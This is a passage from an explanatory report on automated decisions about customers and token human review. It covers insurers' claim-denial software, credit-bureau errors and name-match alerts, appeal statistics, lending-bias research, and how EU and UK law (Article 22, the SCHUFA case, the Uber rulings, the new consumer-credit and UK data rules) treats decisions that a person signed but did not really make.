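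The judge did examine evidence on the last question. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients always receive a separate letter after a PXDX refusal, and three of the six patients had no such letter. The patients alleged that Cigna often hides its use of the system, but offered no evidence of this.

The judge dismissed all six patients' claims for benefits from Cigna but let them amend and refile, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed some of the patients to proceed with claims for unfair competition and for breach of Cigna's duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that these claims survived because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. Cigna's legal risk therefore comes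 partly from allegedly failing to carry out a review it had promised.

The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in late August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the lawyers had agreed to question Cigna's witnesses jointly with lawyers in another PXDX class action, in Connecticut. Two named plaintiffs remained after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026).

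### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of deceased patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth relied on the tool's estimates to stop paying for nursing-home care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

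In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the judge ruled only on whether the claims could proceed, and did not decide what part the tool had played.

Muney told ProPublica that he had also helped build a system to refuse claims in bulk at UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business. The company replied that it uses technology to make fast decisions that comply with the law, but did not directly say whether it had such a system. Muney's account does not concern nH Predict.

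### What appeals can and cannot prove

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, on the grounds that patients win about 90% of appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. These figures can't establish a 90% error rate, since nobody has reviewed the other 99.8% of refusals.

If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct refusal, the true share of wrong refusals lies between two limits:

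lowest possible share = appeal rate × success rate

highest possible share = 1 − appeal rate × (1 − success rate)

Based on the alleged UnitedHealth figures, between 0.18% and 99.98% of refusals were wrong, so the error rate could be almost anything. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, the range would be 4% to 99%.

Refusals that nobody appeals are probably wrong less often than those that people do appeal, because patients with strong cases have more reason to try. But many people with good cases will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. Even Van Terheyden, a doctor, needed two rounds of appeal to succeed. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't show that patients think the refusals are correct.

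Appeal results are imperfect evidence even about the cases people appeal. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the patient sent a missing document, or because paying is cheaper than arguing. It may also uphold a wrong refusal, as Cigna at first did with van Terheyden's.

According to ProPublica, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refused prior authorisations (requests for approval before treatment) in a letter to Cigna. She argued that if this rate was typical of Cigna's commercial plans, PXDX was making patients pay for care that Cigna should have covered. The rate was a good reason to ask Cigna for its figures, but PXDX reviews claims after treatment, and the reversal rate for those could be quite different.

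A high success rate of appeals shows that a fuller review often reaches a different result from the original review. To find out how many refusals are wrong, an insurer would have to give the same fuller review to a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

Even a perfect appeals process would let an insurer keep most of the savings from wrong refusals. If 5% of the 17,800 patients denied payment for the nerve test appealed and all won, Cigna would pay 890 claims and keep the savings on the other 16,910. "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" said Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, describing the insurer's incentive.

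### Ignoring a warning and accepting a refusal

In both the Citigroup and Cigna cases, the easiest click let the process continue, and stopping it would have taken more work. Cigna's doctors allegedly trusted software too much, accepting refusals that were sometimes wrong. The Citigroup trader trusted software too little when dismissing correct warnings, but too much when it displayed the wrong value, because that was the number the trader expected.

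Citigroup's mistake came to light within 15 minutes because the firm's own money was at risk and the trader's screen showed it. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient bears the cost, and the doctor who signed the refusal may never hear of it again. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard, but it showed how many PXDX cases they had handled.

An insurer could add its own hard block by programming its system not to issue a medical refusal until a doctor has opened the file and written a reason. Doctors could then no longer refuse claims in batches of 50, although a hurried doctor could still open a file without reading it and paste in a standard reason. If a claim is too small to be worth a doctor's time, the insurer can pay it without review, as Cigna did with the nerve test before 2014.

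## How are customers wronged, and would accuracy be enough?

A bank doesn't wrong a customer just by refusing a loan they couldn't have repaid, but it can wrong them by hiding its reasons or pretending that a person considered the case. More accurate software would prevent many wrongful refusals, but it wouldn't make the bank more open or honest about how it makes decisions.

### One coding error and 600,000 low scores

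On 17 March 2022, Equifax, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that prepared data for credit scores. Some scoring models use lengths of time, such as how long ago a borrower last paid late. From the change until 8 April, the server calculated these from a fixed date instead of the current one.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, investigated and found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. For about 139,000 of them, the error was 25 points or more. The CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for this error and for its handling of complaints about credit files. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

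Most of the 600,000 probably lost nothing, because a ten-point difference matters only to someone close to a lender's threshold. The CFPB estimated that thousands may have received worse credit terms. Suppose a lender refuses anyone below 640, and an applicant whose true score is 655 arrives with a score of 630. The loan officer sees a low score and a matching recommendation to refuse. Even with plenty of time, the officer would be unlikely to find the error from that one file. An analyst who compared this week's scores with last month's would have had a better chance of finding it.

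Applying to a second lender might not have helped the applicant either. A loan officer who misreads dates harms only the applicants that officer handles, but Equifax sold its scores to many lenders, so the same mistake could affect an applicant at each of them.

### A name match at a car dealership

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check. The report, from TransUnion, another large credit bureau, carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on that list. The salesman told Ramirez he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car.

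The federal appeals court opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (9th Cir. 2020) shows how easily the salesman could have found the mistake. The report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and named two supposed matches, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. But the salesman refused to check further. A business that deals with someone on the list risks a heavy fine, while one that turns away an innocent customer loses only one sale. This dealer didn't lose the sale, because Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

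When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him his report contained no alert. The company then mailed him a copy of the report without the alert, and a day later sent a separate letter saying his name was a potential match. The letter didn't explain how to dispute the match. He cancelled a family holiday abroad, consulted a lawyer and wrote to TransUnion, which finally removed the alert.

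TransUnion's software compared only first and last names. The company had recently tightened the matching, which cut the false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. But almost nobody who applies for a car loan is on the Treasury's list. If a million people apply and one of them is on it, a 0.5% rate produces about 5,000 false alerts and at most one true one. Nearly every alert is then wrong, even though the software is right about 99.5% of applicants. TransUnion could not show the court that any alert it had sold was correct.

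Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), five of the nine justices held that only 1,853 of these people could sue over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses. The majority compared the other 6,332 people's alerts to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

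That may be a sensible limit on who can claim damages in a federal court, but it is an incomplete account of who was wronged. TransUnion was equally careless with all 8,185 people, and the 6,332 were lucky that no lender asked for their reports in those seven months.

### Reasons

A customer who doesn't know why a firm refused her can only guess whether to correct a mistake, change her circumstances or try a different kind of lender. The firm already has the reason, or ought to, and can usually share it easily, so it owes her an explanation. The law professor Danielle Citron made an early version of this argument in 2008, about American government computer systems that cut off people's benefits without properly explaining why.

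Even an accurate refusal should come with reasons, because the applicant can act on them. If someone tells her that she was refused for having too much debt, she can pay some of it off and apply again next year.

However, the reason has to be specific. If Equifax's error pushed someone's score below a threshold, "Your credit score is too low" would have been true but would not have helped them find the error. Suppose the fixed date made an old late payment look recent. If the letter had given "a missed payment in the past year" as the reason, the customer could have replied that she missed it three years ago.

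Firms can have good reasons not to explain a decision in full. A bank that suspects money laundering may have to withhold its reasons, though it can still ask the customer about the payment. A lender may worry that applicants will change whatever its model measures without becoming safer to lend to. But it can tell an applicant what counted against her without publishing its formula.

The argument does not require a human to make the decision. Software that follows fixed rules can report which rule an applicant failed, and that explanation may be closer to the real reason than one from an officer who refused on a hunch and justified the refusal later. A model with 20,000 variables is harder to explain honestly, so a lender has reason to choose a simpler model if it predicts nearly as well.

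### A way to contest the decision

Ramirez knew the reason for his refusal within minutes, but knowing it didn't get him the car. He also needed someone who would look at his date of birth and could act on it. Every system makes mistakes, and the customer often knows the fact that would reveal one. A firm that makes serious decisions about people should therefore let them present such facts to someone who can change the result. The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 that American law should give people such a right against AI decisions.

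An essay in the online magazine Psyche argues that appeals can increase the number of errors. In its hypothetical example, wealthy parents file most of the appeals against their children's low grades, and reviewers raise the grades even though they were correct.

The same could happen in lending. In the earlier example, software refused 150 applicants, of whom 80 would have repaid and 70 would not. Suppose 10 of the 80 appeal and 8 succeed, while 30 of the 70 appeal and 12 succeed. The appeals correct 8 errors and create 12. If 40 of the 80 appeal instead, and the same share succeed, the appeals correct 32 errors and still create 12. An appeal process therefore does more good if people with strong cases find it easy to use, and if the staff who hear appeals can tell a strong case from a weak one.

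The essay concludes that review should look at how the whole system performs, as well as at individual cases. TransUnion's history supports this. Another customer, Sandra Cortez, sued the company in 2005 over a false match that had delayed her car purchase for hours. In August 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict for her and noted that TransUnion could have compared dates of birth. The company changed "match" to "potential match" and required names to match exactly, but six months later it still wasn't comparing dates of birth. Cortez's success in contesting her own alert did not help Ramirez.

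But firms also need individual complaints to find faults in the system. A manager who saw the false-positive rate fall from 5% to 0.5% might have been pleased with the software. It took people like Ramirez to show the harm the remaining alerts were causing.

An appeal can be as nominal as the original review. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB found the usual process almost entirely automated. Equifax reduced each complaint to one or two numeric codes, perhaps with a short note, and sent it to the company that had supplied the disputed information. That company replied with a two-digit code, which Equifax accepted without any review in the vast majority of cases. Customers could upload documents to prove their case, but staff never looked at most of them.

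Some customers then received a letter stating both that Equifax had verified the disputed item as accurate and that it had deleted it. If a customer disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days without new evidence, the complaint was presumed frivolous under another rule, even if the item was still wrong because nobody had investigated it. All of these customers had a formal right to contest the items.

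### A human decision

Many governments go further and say that a person should make the final decision. *The right to human decision* (2026) finds that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, have endorsed such a right in guidelines on the ethics of AI. It would cover important decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a housing loan.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons why human oversight might make decisions fairer: people can catch a system's errors and biases, be held accountable for the result in a way software cannot, and respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. If fairness requires these things and only a person can provide them, customers are owed human involvement in decisions about them.

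Evidence on whether human review reduces errors is mixed. Review improved lending when evaluators had good information and made their own decision first, but the German savings-bank advisers, who had only the model's data, made about as many errors as they corrected. A right to a human decision based on reducing errors would therefore apply only where human review reduces them.

A bank can be held accountable for the refusals its software issues without a person deciding every case, just as a manufacturer can be held accountable for a faulty machine. An employee's signature may even weaken accountability if it lets the firm blame someone who had no real choice.

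Empathy is the most persuasive of the three. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of problems at home and extends a deadline. The bank employee who told a colleague to process the parents' mortgage manually did something similar. But people don't extend empathy evenly. Loan officers at the Chinese lender added less value when the borrower came from their own home town, possibly because they were too generous to people who reminded them of themselves. A stranger with an unfamiliar accent might receive less empathy.

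In 2020, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and concluded that none supports a general right. He argued that people should usually have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A model is well calibrated if its predictions match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 10% of the applicants it gives a 10% risk of default do default.

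That is a useful demand, but calibration alone is a weak standard. In the example of 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default, a model that gave everyone a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell any two applicants apart. Even a much better model can be right about parents on leave as a group but miss that one of them returns to a full salary next month. A customer would need both a model that distinguishes well between people and a way to add facts it lacks.

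*A Right to a Better Decision*, a comment on Huq's work in The Regulatory Review, makes clear that he was asking about government decisions. Lenders differ from governments in ways that could strengthen or weaken the case for a human decision. A refused borrower can usually try another bank, while a citizen has only one tax authority. But the borrower has less choice if every bank uses the same credit score. Governments also owe citizens legal protections that private firms may not owe their customers.

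Some people will still feel degraded when a machine judges them, whatever the results. That feeling deserves some weight, and a bank would treat its customers well by offering a conversation to anyone who asks. But the feeling is a weaker basis for a general right, partly because a hurried officer with a score on the screen also judges applicants by how similar people behaved in the past.

### Loan examiners with the wrong target

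Anyone who wants a human decision has to compare the software with the people who would replace it. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied loan examiners at a high-interest British lender. The examiners decided on the spot whether to approve first-time applicants, using standard credit information and little conversation. They couldn't change the loan's amount or price.

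The researchers looked for bias by comparing applicants who barely qualified for a loan. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, these borderline borrowers should be about equally profitable whatever group they belong to. If borderline immigrant borrowers are more profitable than borderline native borrowers, the examiners must have held immigrants to a higher standard.

The researchers identified borderline cases using the lender's rota, which assigned applicants to examiners almost at random among those of the same nationality. Some examiners were lenient and others strict. Borderline cases were applicants whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse.

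Borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-term profit than borderline applicants born in Britain. Older borderline applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. There was no significant difference between men and women.

The examiners don't seem to have been prejudiced in the ordinary sense. The lender judged examiners by whether borrowers defaulted in the short run, and the researchers found no bias by that measure. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to have trouble repaying early on, even when they were just as profitable over time, so an examiner who wanted a good record had a reason to refuse them.

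The researchers then estimated what would have happened if a machine-learning model had chosen borrowers by their predicted long-term profit. The lender would have earned about 61% more per applicant on borderline decisions and over 21% more per applicant overall, and the bias would have disappeared. These figures are less certain than results from a trial of the model would be, because the researchers had to estimate the results for strict examiners from people approved by the most lenient examiner.

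This is good evidence against assuming that human judgement protects minorities, but weaker evidence that software does, because the software also had a different target, long-term profit. The examiners' decisions closely matched a rule designed to minimise early defaults. If the lender had trained its software on early defaults, the software would probably have refused the same immigrant and older applicants, and more consistently. A manager could also have judged the examiners by long-term profit, although the examiners might have predicted it less accurately than a model.

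The examiners also had little chance to show what humans do well, since they had almost no time with applicants and no outside information. Long-term profit measures a loan's value to the lender. A borrower who struggles with an expensive loan for two years may regret taking it even if the lender profits.

Dobbie and colleagues still give lenders a practical reason to prefer software. A lender that notices its model has the wrong target can change the target for every applicant at once. Changing what dozens of examiners have learned to look for takes longer, and they may not know they are looking for it.

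### The appearance of a human decision

A bank misleads customers if it has a loan officer sign the software's refusals when the officer had no real influence over them. The signature implies that the officer considered the application, and customers may act on that false belief. None of the arguments so far counts against this practice, since they show at most that the signature is useless. But a firm shouldn't lead customers to rely on something it knows to be false, so it shouldn't present nominal review as a human decision.

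Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser argued in 2019 that it matters whether people appear to be involved in a decision, not just whether they are. When a system appears to involve people but doesn't, or the reverse, individuals find it harder to decide how to deal with it, and society finds it harder to govern.

An officer's signature on a refusal made by software can influence what the customer does next. If she believes that an experienced officer has weighed her case, she may reasonably conclude that an appeal is pointless, whereas knowing that software refused her on the basis of six figures would give her a reason to check them. The false impression therefore does most damage when the refusal is wrong, though a bank might reply that a correct refusal does no harm, whoever seems to have made it.

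Customers of the German savings bank were more willing to follow the same advice when they thought a banker was involved. The advice was mostly right, so a truthful label might have led some of them to ignore good advice. A bank could respond by publishing how often its advice turns out to be right. If it invented a banker's contribution instead, customers would trust bad advice as much as good advice.

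This objection applies no matter how accurate the software is. A firm can easily meet it by either giving the officer real influence or telling customers that software made the decision. So the argument supports being honest about the review more than it supports having the review.

### Automation with an appeal, or a signature

A lender could therefore say openly that software makes its refusals, and move its officers from signing them to handling appeals. Whether customers would be better off depends on the software and the appeals. The table compares two invented lenders with 1,000 applicants each. The first uses the software from the earlier example, and its officers sign all 150 refusals. The second uses somewhat better software, approves the same number of applicants who later default before any appeals are heard, and sends every refused applicant specific reasons and an invitation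 to appeal.

| | Signed refusals | Automated refusals with appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable borrowers refused at first | 80 | 60 |
| Reliable borrowers who appeal | 4 | 20 |
| Reliable borrowers approved on appeal | 2 | 15 |
| Defaulters approved on appeal | 0 | 3 |
| Reliable borrowers still refused | 78 | 45 |

Of the 33 people who benefit, 20 benefit from better software and 13 from better appeals. If 10 other applicants also appeal, the second lender has 30 appeals to hear. At 18 minutes each, they take 540 minutes of staff time, more than twice the 255 minutes needed to sign 150 refusals at 1.7 minutes each, but the second lender uses that time on cases where someone has a fact to add.

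With these numbers, the automated lender is better for customers and more honest with them. But a lender could easily copy only the cheap half, dismissing the officers and handling appeals as Equifax handled disputes. Customers would then gain only from the better software. Nominal reviewers at least stop an occasional absurd refusal, and a firm that still employs them could give them more time.

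Even in the good version, 45 reliable borrowers are still refused, and 40 of them never appealed. Some won't have understood the letter, and others will have found a loan elsewhere or given up. The lender can find more of them only by re-examining refusals that nobody contested. A full check of all 130 refusals (60 reliable borrowers and 70 defaulters) before the letters go out would include people who would never complain, but it would take six reviewers.

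An appeal also comes too late for some decisions. A borrower wrongly refused a loan can often wait two weeks for a correction, though she may lose the house she wanted. But a family whose bank freezes its account may not be able to buy food that evening, and a patient can't go back and receive the nursing care she missed because her insurer stopped paying for it. When a mistake would cause harm within days, someone with the time and authority to prevent it should review the case before the decision takes effect.

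## When does European and British law treat a decision as automated although a person signed it?

Under EU law, a decision still counts as automated if the person who signed it had no real influence on it. Britain wrote a similar test into a statute that took effect in February 2026. Neither law sets a rate at which reviewers must disagree with the software, and courts have decided too few cases to settle what counts as real influence.

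A customer's rights depend on whether the law treats a decision as automated. In the EU, a firm that lets software alone make an important decision about someone needs a legal exception and usually has to offer a human review afterwards. If an employee took a meaningful part in the decision, the firm owes the customer much less. A firm whose human review is nominal therefore has a reason to present it as meaningful.

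### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying on automated processing alone when they assessed someone's behaviour.

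Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is solely automated and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the EU's highest court reads the word broadly enough to include a credit score, so a decision can exist before anyone refuses a loan.

The word "solely" could let firms avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding an employee to the process. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines influence regulators but don't bind courts.

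A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers. Freezing a bank account can also be serious enough to count. Citigroup's mistaken share order, however costly, falls outside the rule because it wasn't a decision about a person.

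If all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

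Most lenders would like to use the contract exception, but its scope is uncertain. A bank has to assess applicants before it lends, but it isn't clear that software has to do this alone. The lender with 1,000 applications a day could argue that it would need 43 reviewers to check them all properly. A refused applicant could reply that seven reviewers would be enough to check the refusals. The 2017 guidelines favour the applicant, because they don't treat automation as necessary when the firm has a less intrusive way to reach the same goal. They don't specify how much a firm must be willing to spend on that alternative.

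### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case concerns a German woman known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after Schufa, the credit bureau, supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa for the data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

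The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged this in an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

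The Court found that all three conditions were met. The score counted as a decision because the word covers many acts that can affect a person. Schufa produced it automatically by profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as whether someone will repay. The score also affected applicants significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

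The Court rejected the view that only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, partly because that would leave a gap in legal protection. Schufa would owe OQ no information about how it had calculated the score, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might owe her that information, but generally wouldn't have it. The restrictions in Article 22 also wouldn't apply to Schufa's scoring, even if the score determined the result.

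This argument answers Schufa's defence well. A company that controls the most important step shouldn't avoid responsibility just because another company sends the refusal letter. But the ruling also makes things difficult for credit bureaus, which now need one of the three exceptions for scores that lenders rely on heavily. A bureau usually has no contract with the applicant. German law covers only the use of scores, so the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it authorised bureaus to produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

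It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. A refused applicant doesn't have to object before the firm is in breach.

### Three lenders and the same score

The Court did not need to say how a lender should measure whether it "draws strongly" on a score, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Suppose three lenders each receive 1,000 applications with a bureau's score, and at each lender 200 applicants score below the threshold. Staff can still approve those applicants.

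| Lender | Staff depart from a low score | Approved anyway | Refused | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1 | 199 | Almost certainly |
| B | 10% | 20 | 180 | Probably |
| C | 40% | 80 | 120 | Uncertain, perhaps not |

Lender A fits the facts of the SCHUFA case. Lender B is harder to classify because it is unclear whether nine refusals in ten count as "almost all cases". The court also described the score as playing "a determining role", which is probably true at lender B, where a low score still settles most applications.

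Lender C could argue that the score can't be decisive because its staff often reach a different result. But if it refuses only 5% of applicants with good scores, a low score makes refusal 12 times as likely, and an applicant could reasonably say that the lender draws strongly on the score. The Court's phrases fit lender A equally well, but they support different conclusions about lender C.

The percentages also mean little unless the lender measures how often staff depart from low scores. Lender C might say that staff depart from the score in 40% of all applications, or 400 of the 1,000. All 400 could be applicants with good scores whom staff refused for other reasons. The lender would still refuse all 200 applicants with low scores, as in the SCHUFA case.

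If Lender A's officers check each file properly, their decisions are probably not solely automated. The bureau's score may still be an automated decision, because the outcome depends heavily on it. An applicant could then have rights under Article 22 against the bureau but not the lender. If the officers sign without checking, the applicant may have those rights against both.

Under this test, the bureau's legal position also depends on how each lender uses the score. The same score could count as an automated decision when lender A buys it but not when lender C does, so a careful bureau would have to ask each lender about its use.

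It is also unclear how the judgment applies when a bank produces the score itself. The Court was concerned about decisions split between companies, whereas a bank with its own model has all the information the applicant needs. The bank could still call its model's output a preparatory step and rely on an officer's signature. A court could extend the SCHUFA reasoning to that case, or ask whether the officer's review was merely token.

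### What an explanation has to contain

Customers can ask a firm for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the customer's own result. The Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in a case against the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the bureau's automated credit check.

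The customer has a right to know the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. Sending her a formula isn't enough, because she probably couldn't use it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

A bank might write to the parents on leave: "We used a monthly income of €2,400. With an income of €3,600 and the same debts, we would have approved the loan." The parents would see at once that the bank had used their temporary income.

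A firm can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. It can't just refuse, as Schufa did with OQ. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered Schufa to explain individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

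A customer's right to an explanation of a bank's reasoning depends on whether the decision was automated. If the bank persuades a court that an officer really made the decision, this right is much weaker, although she can still ask for the personal data the bank holds. A customer whose officer signed without looking may therefore have the most trouble getting an explanation, because she first has to show that the officer did not really decide.

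### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The best-known ruling on token human review concerns the taxi service Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers demanded to know how Uber had decided, and it replied that its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated every case by hand. In 2021, a lower court in Amsterdam accepted that people had taken a real part in the decisions.

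The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted drivers after a first warning and used those conversations to decide whether to close their accounts.

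According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three drivers, but that a fourth had not sufficiently shown this. The court also rejected Uber's attempt to withhold everything as a trade secret. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling against the company in October 2023, which led to penalty payments of €584,000.

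Uber could name a team and describe a procedure, but it couldn't show what the team had done in these cases. So if a bank claims that officers review each refusal, its files should show what they looked at and, in at least some cases, what they changed. However, this was one national court's ruling about drivers, and courts in other countries don't have to follow it.

### Fines

Dutch regulators fined Uber a much larger amount, €824,990,000, in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and not telling drivers enough about it. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

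The fine against Uber does little to clarify how the law treats nominal human review, because the decision rests on a "complete absence" of human intervention, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority. The decision covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent ones for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). Uber has appealed.

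Fines for automated credit refusals have been far smaller. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023. The bank's software had refused a credit card to a man with a high regular income and a good credit score, and the bank gave him only general information when he asked why. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025, also over automated refusals of credit cards to people with good credit. Neither case involved an officer who signed without reading, and in both the firm's main failure was not explaining the refusal properly.

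Authorities can also act without imposing a fine. PPC Land reports that Austria's regulator ruled certain automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. An order to stop may worry a lender more than a fine of a few hundred thousand euros, because it can force the lender to change how it handles every application.

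### New consumer-credit rights from 20 November 2026

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives borrowers rights that don't depend on whether a decision was solely automated. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. The rules cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" deals.

The new rights apply when a lender's assessment of a borrower *involves* automated processing of personal data. An officer's signature makes no difference, however carefully the officer read the file. The borrower can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes three things:

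- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision;
- a chance to give their own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The lender must tell borrowers about this right. If it refuses an application, it must also tell them if the assessment relied on automated processing and how to contest the refusal.

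Under the directive, a refused borrower can ask for a review without first working out what happened inside the bank. This improves on Article 22, under which the customer may have to challenge a signed decision without seeing how the bank reached it. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require a different officer to carry it out, so a lender could make these reviews as nominal as Equifax's handling of disputes. Many borrowers also won't get a review because they have to ask for one and won't do so.

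These rights come from a directive, which each country puts into its own law, so details and enforcement may vary. They also don't cover mortgages. When a bank refuses a mortgage, EU law requires it to tell the applicants promptly and, where relevant, to say that the decision was based on automated processing, but gives them no matching right to a review. The parents on leave would therefore still depend on Article 22.

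### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles apply only to decisions made from that date.

 

A lender can now generally let software alone refuse a loan if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides a set of safeguards; previously it needed an exception. It must tell customers about the decision, let them make their case, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

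The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision with only a token signature is therefore solely automated under the statute itself, not only under guidelines. Anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could make the test easier or harder to pass.

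The regulator's most detailed reading is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office published in March. It expects a reviewer to do or have five things:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
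- take account of the relevant data and factors.

Reviewers should meet these criteria in every case. If a bank checks one refusal in 20, the other 19 are still automated. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. In one of the draft's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. The original decision has no meaningful human involvement, even though the customer can appeal.

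Under the draft, an employee who only enters the couple's income on the mortgage application doesn't make the decision human, and neither does someone who designed the system. A British bank would therefore probably fail if it argued that its decisions are human because people chose the threshold.

According to another part of the draft, software that merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, may not be making a decision at all. This might give a lender a better argument, though it applies more easily to a rule that refuses applicants under 18 than to one that refuses everyone with a score below 640. The score is itself an evaluation of the applicant, and the draft lists the automatic refusal of online credit among its examples of significant effects.

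An officer with 1.7 minutes per file may have full authority to override and still fail the last criterion, because that is too little time to take account of the relevant data. The draft sets no minimum time or override rate, but it tells firms to record how the person was involved. A separate draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

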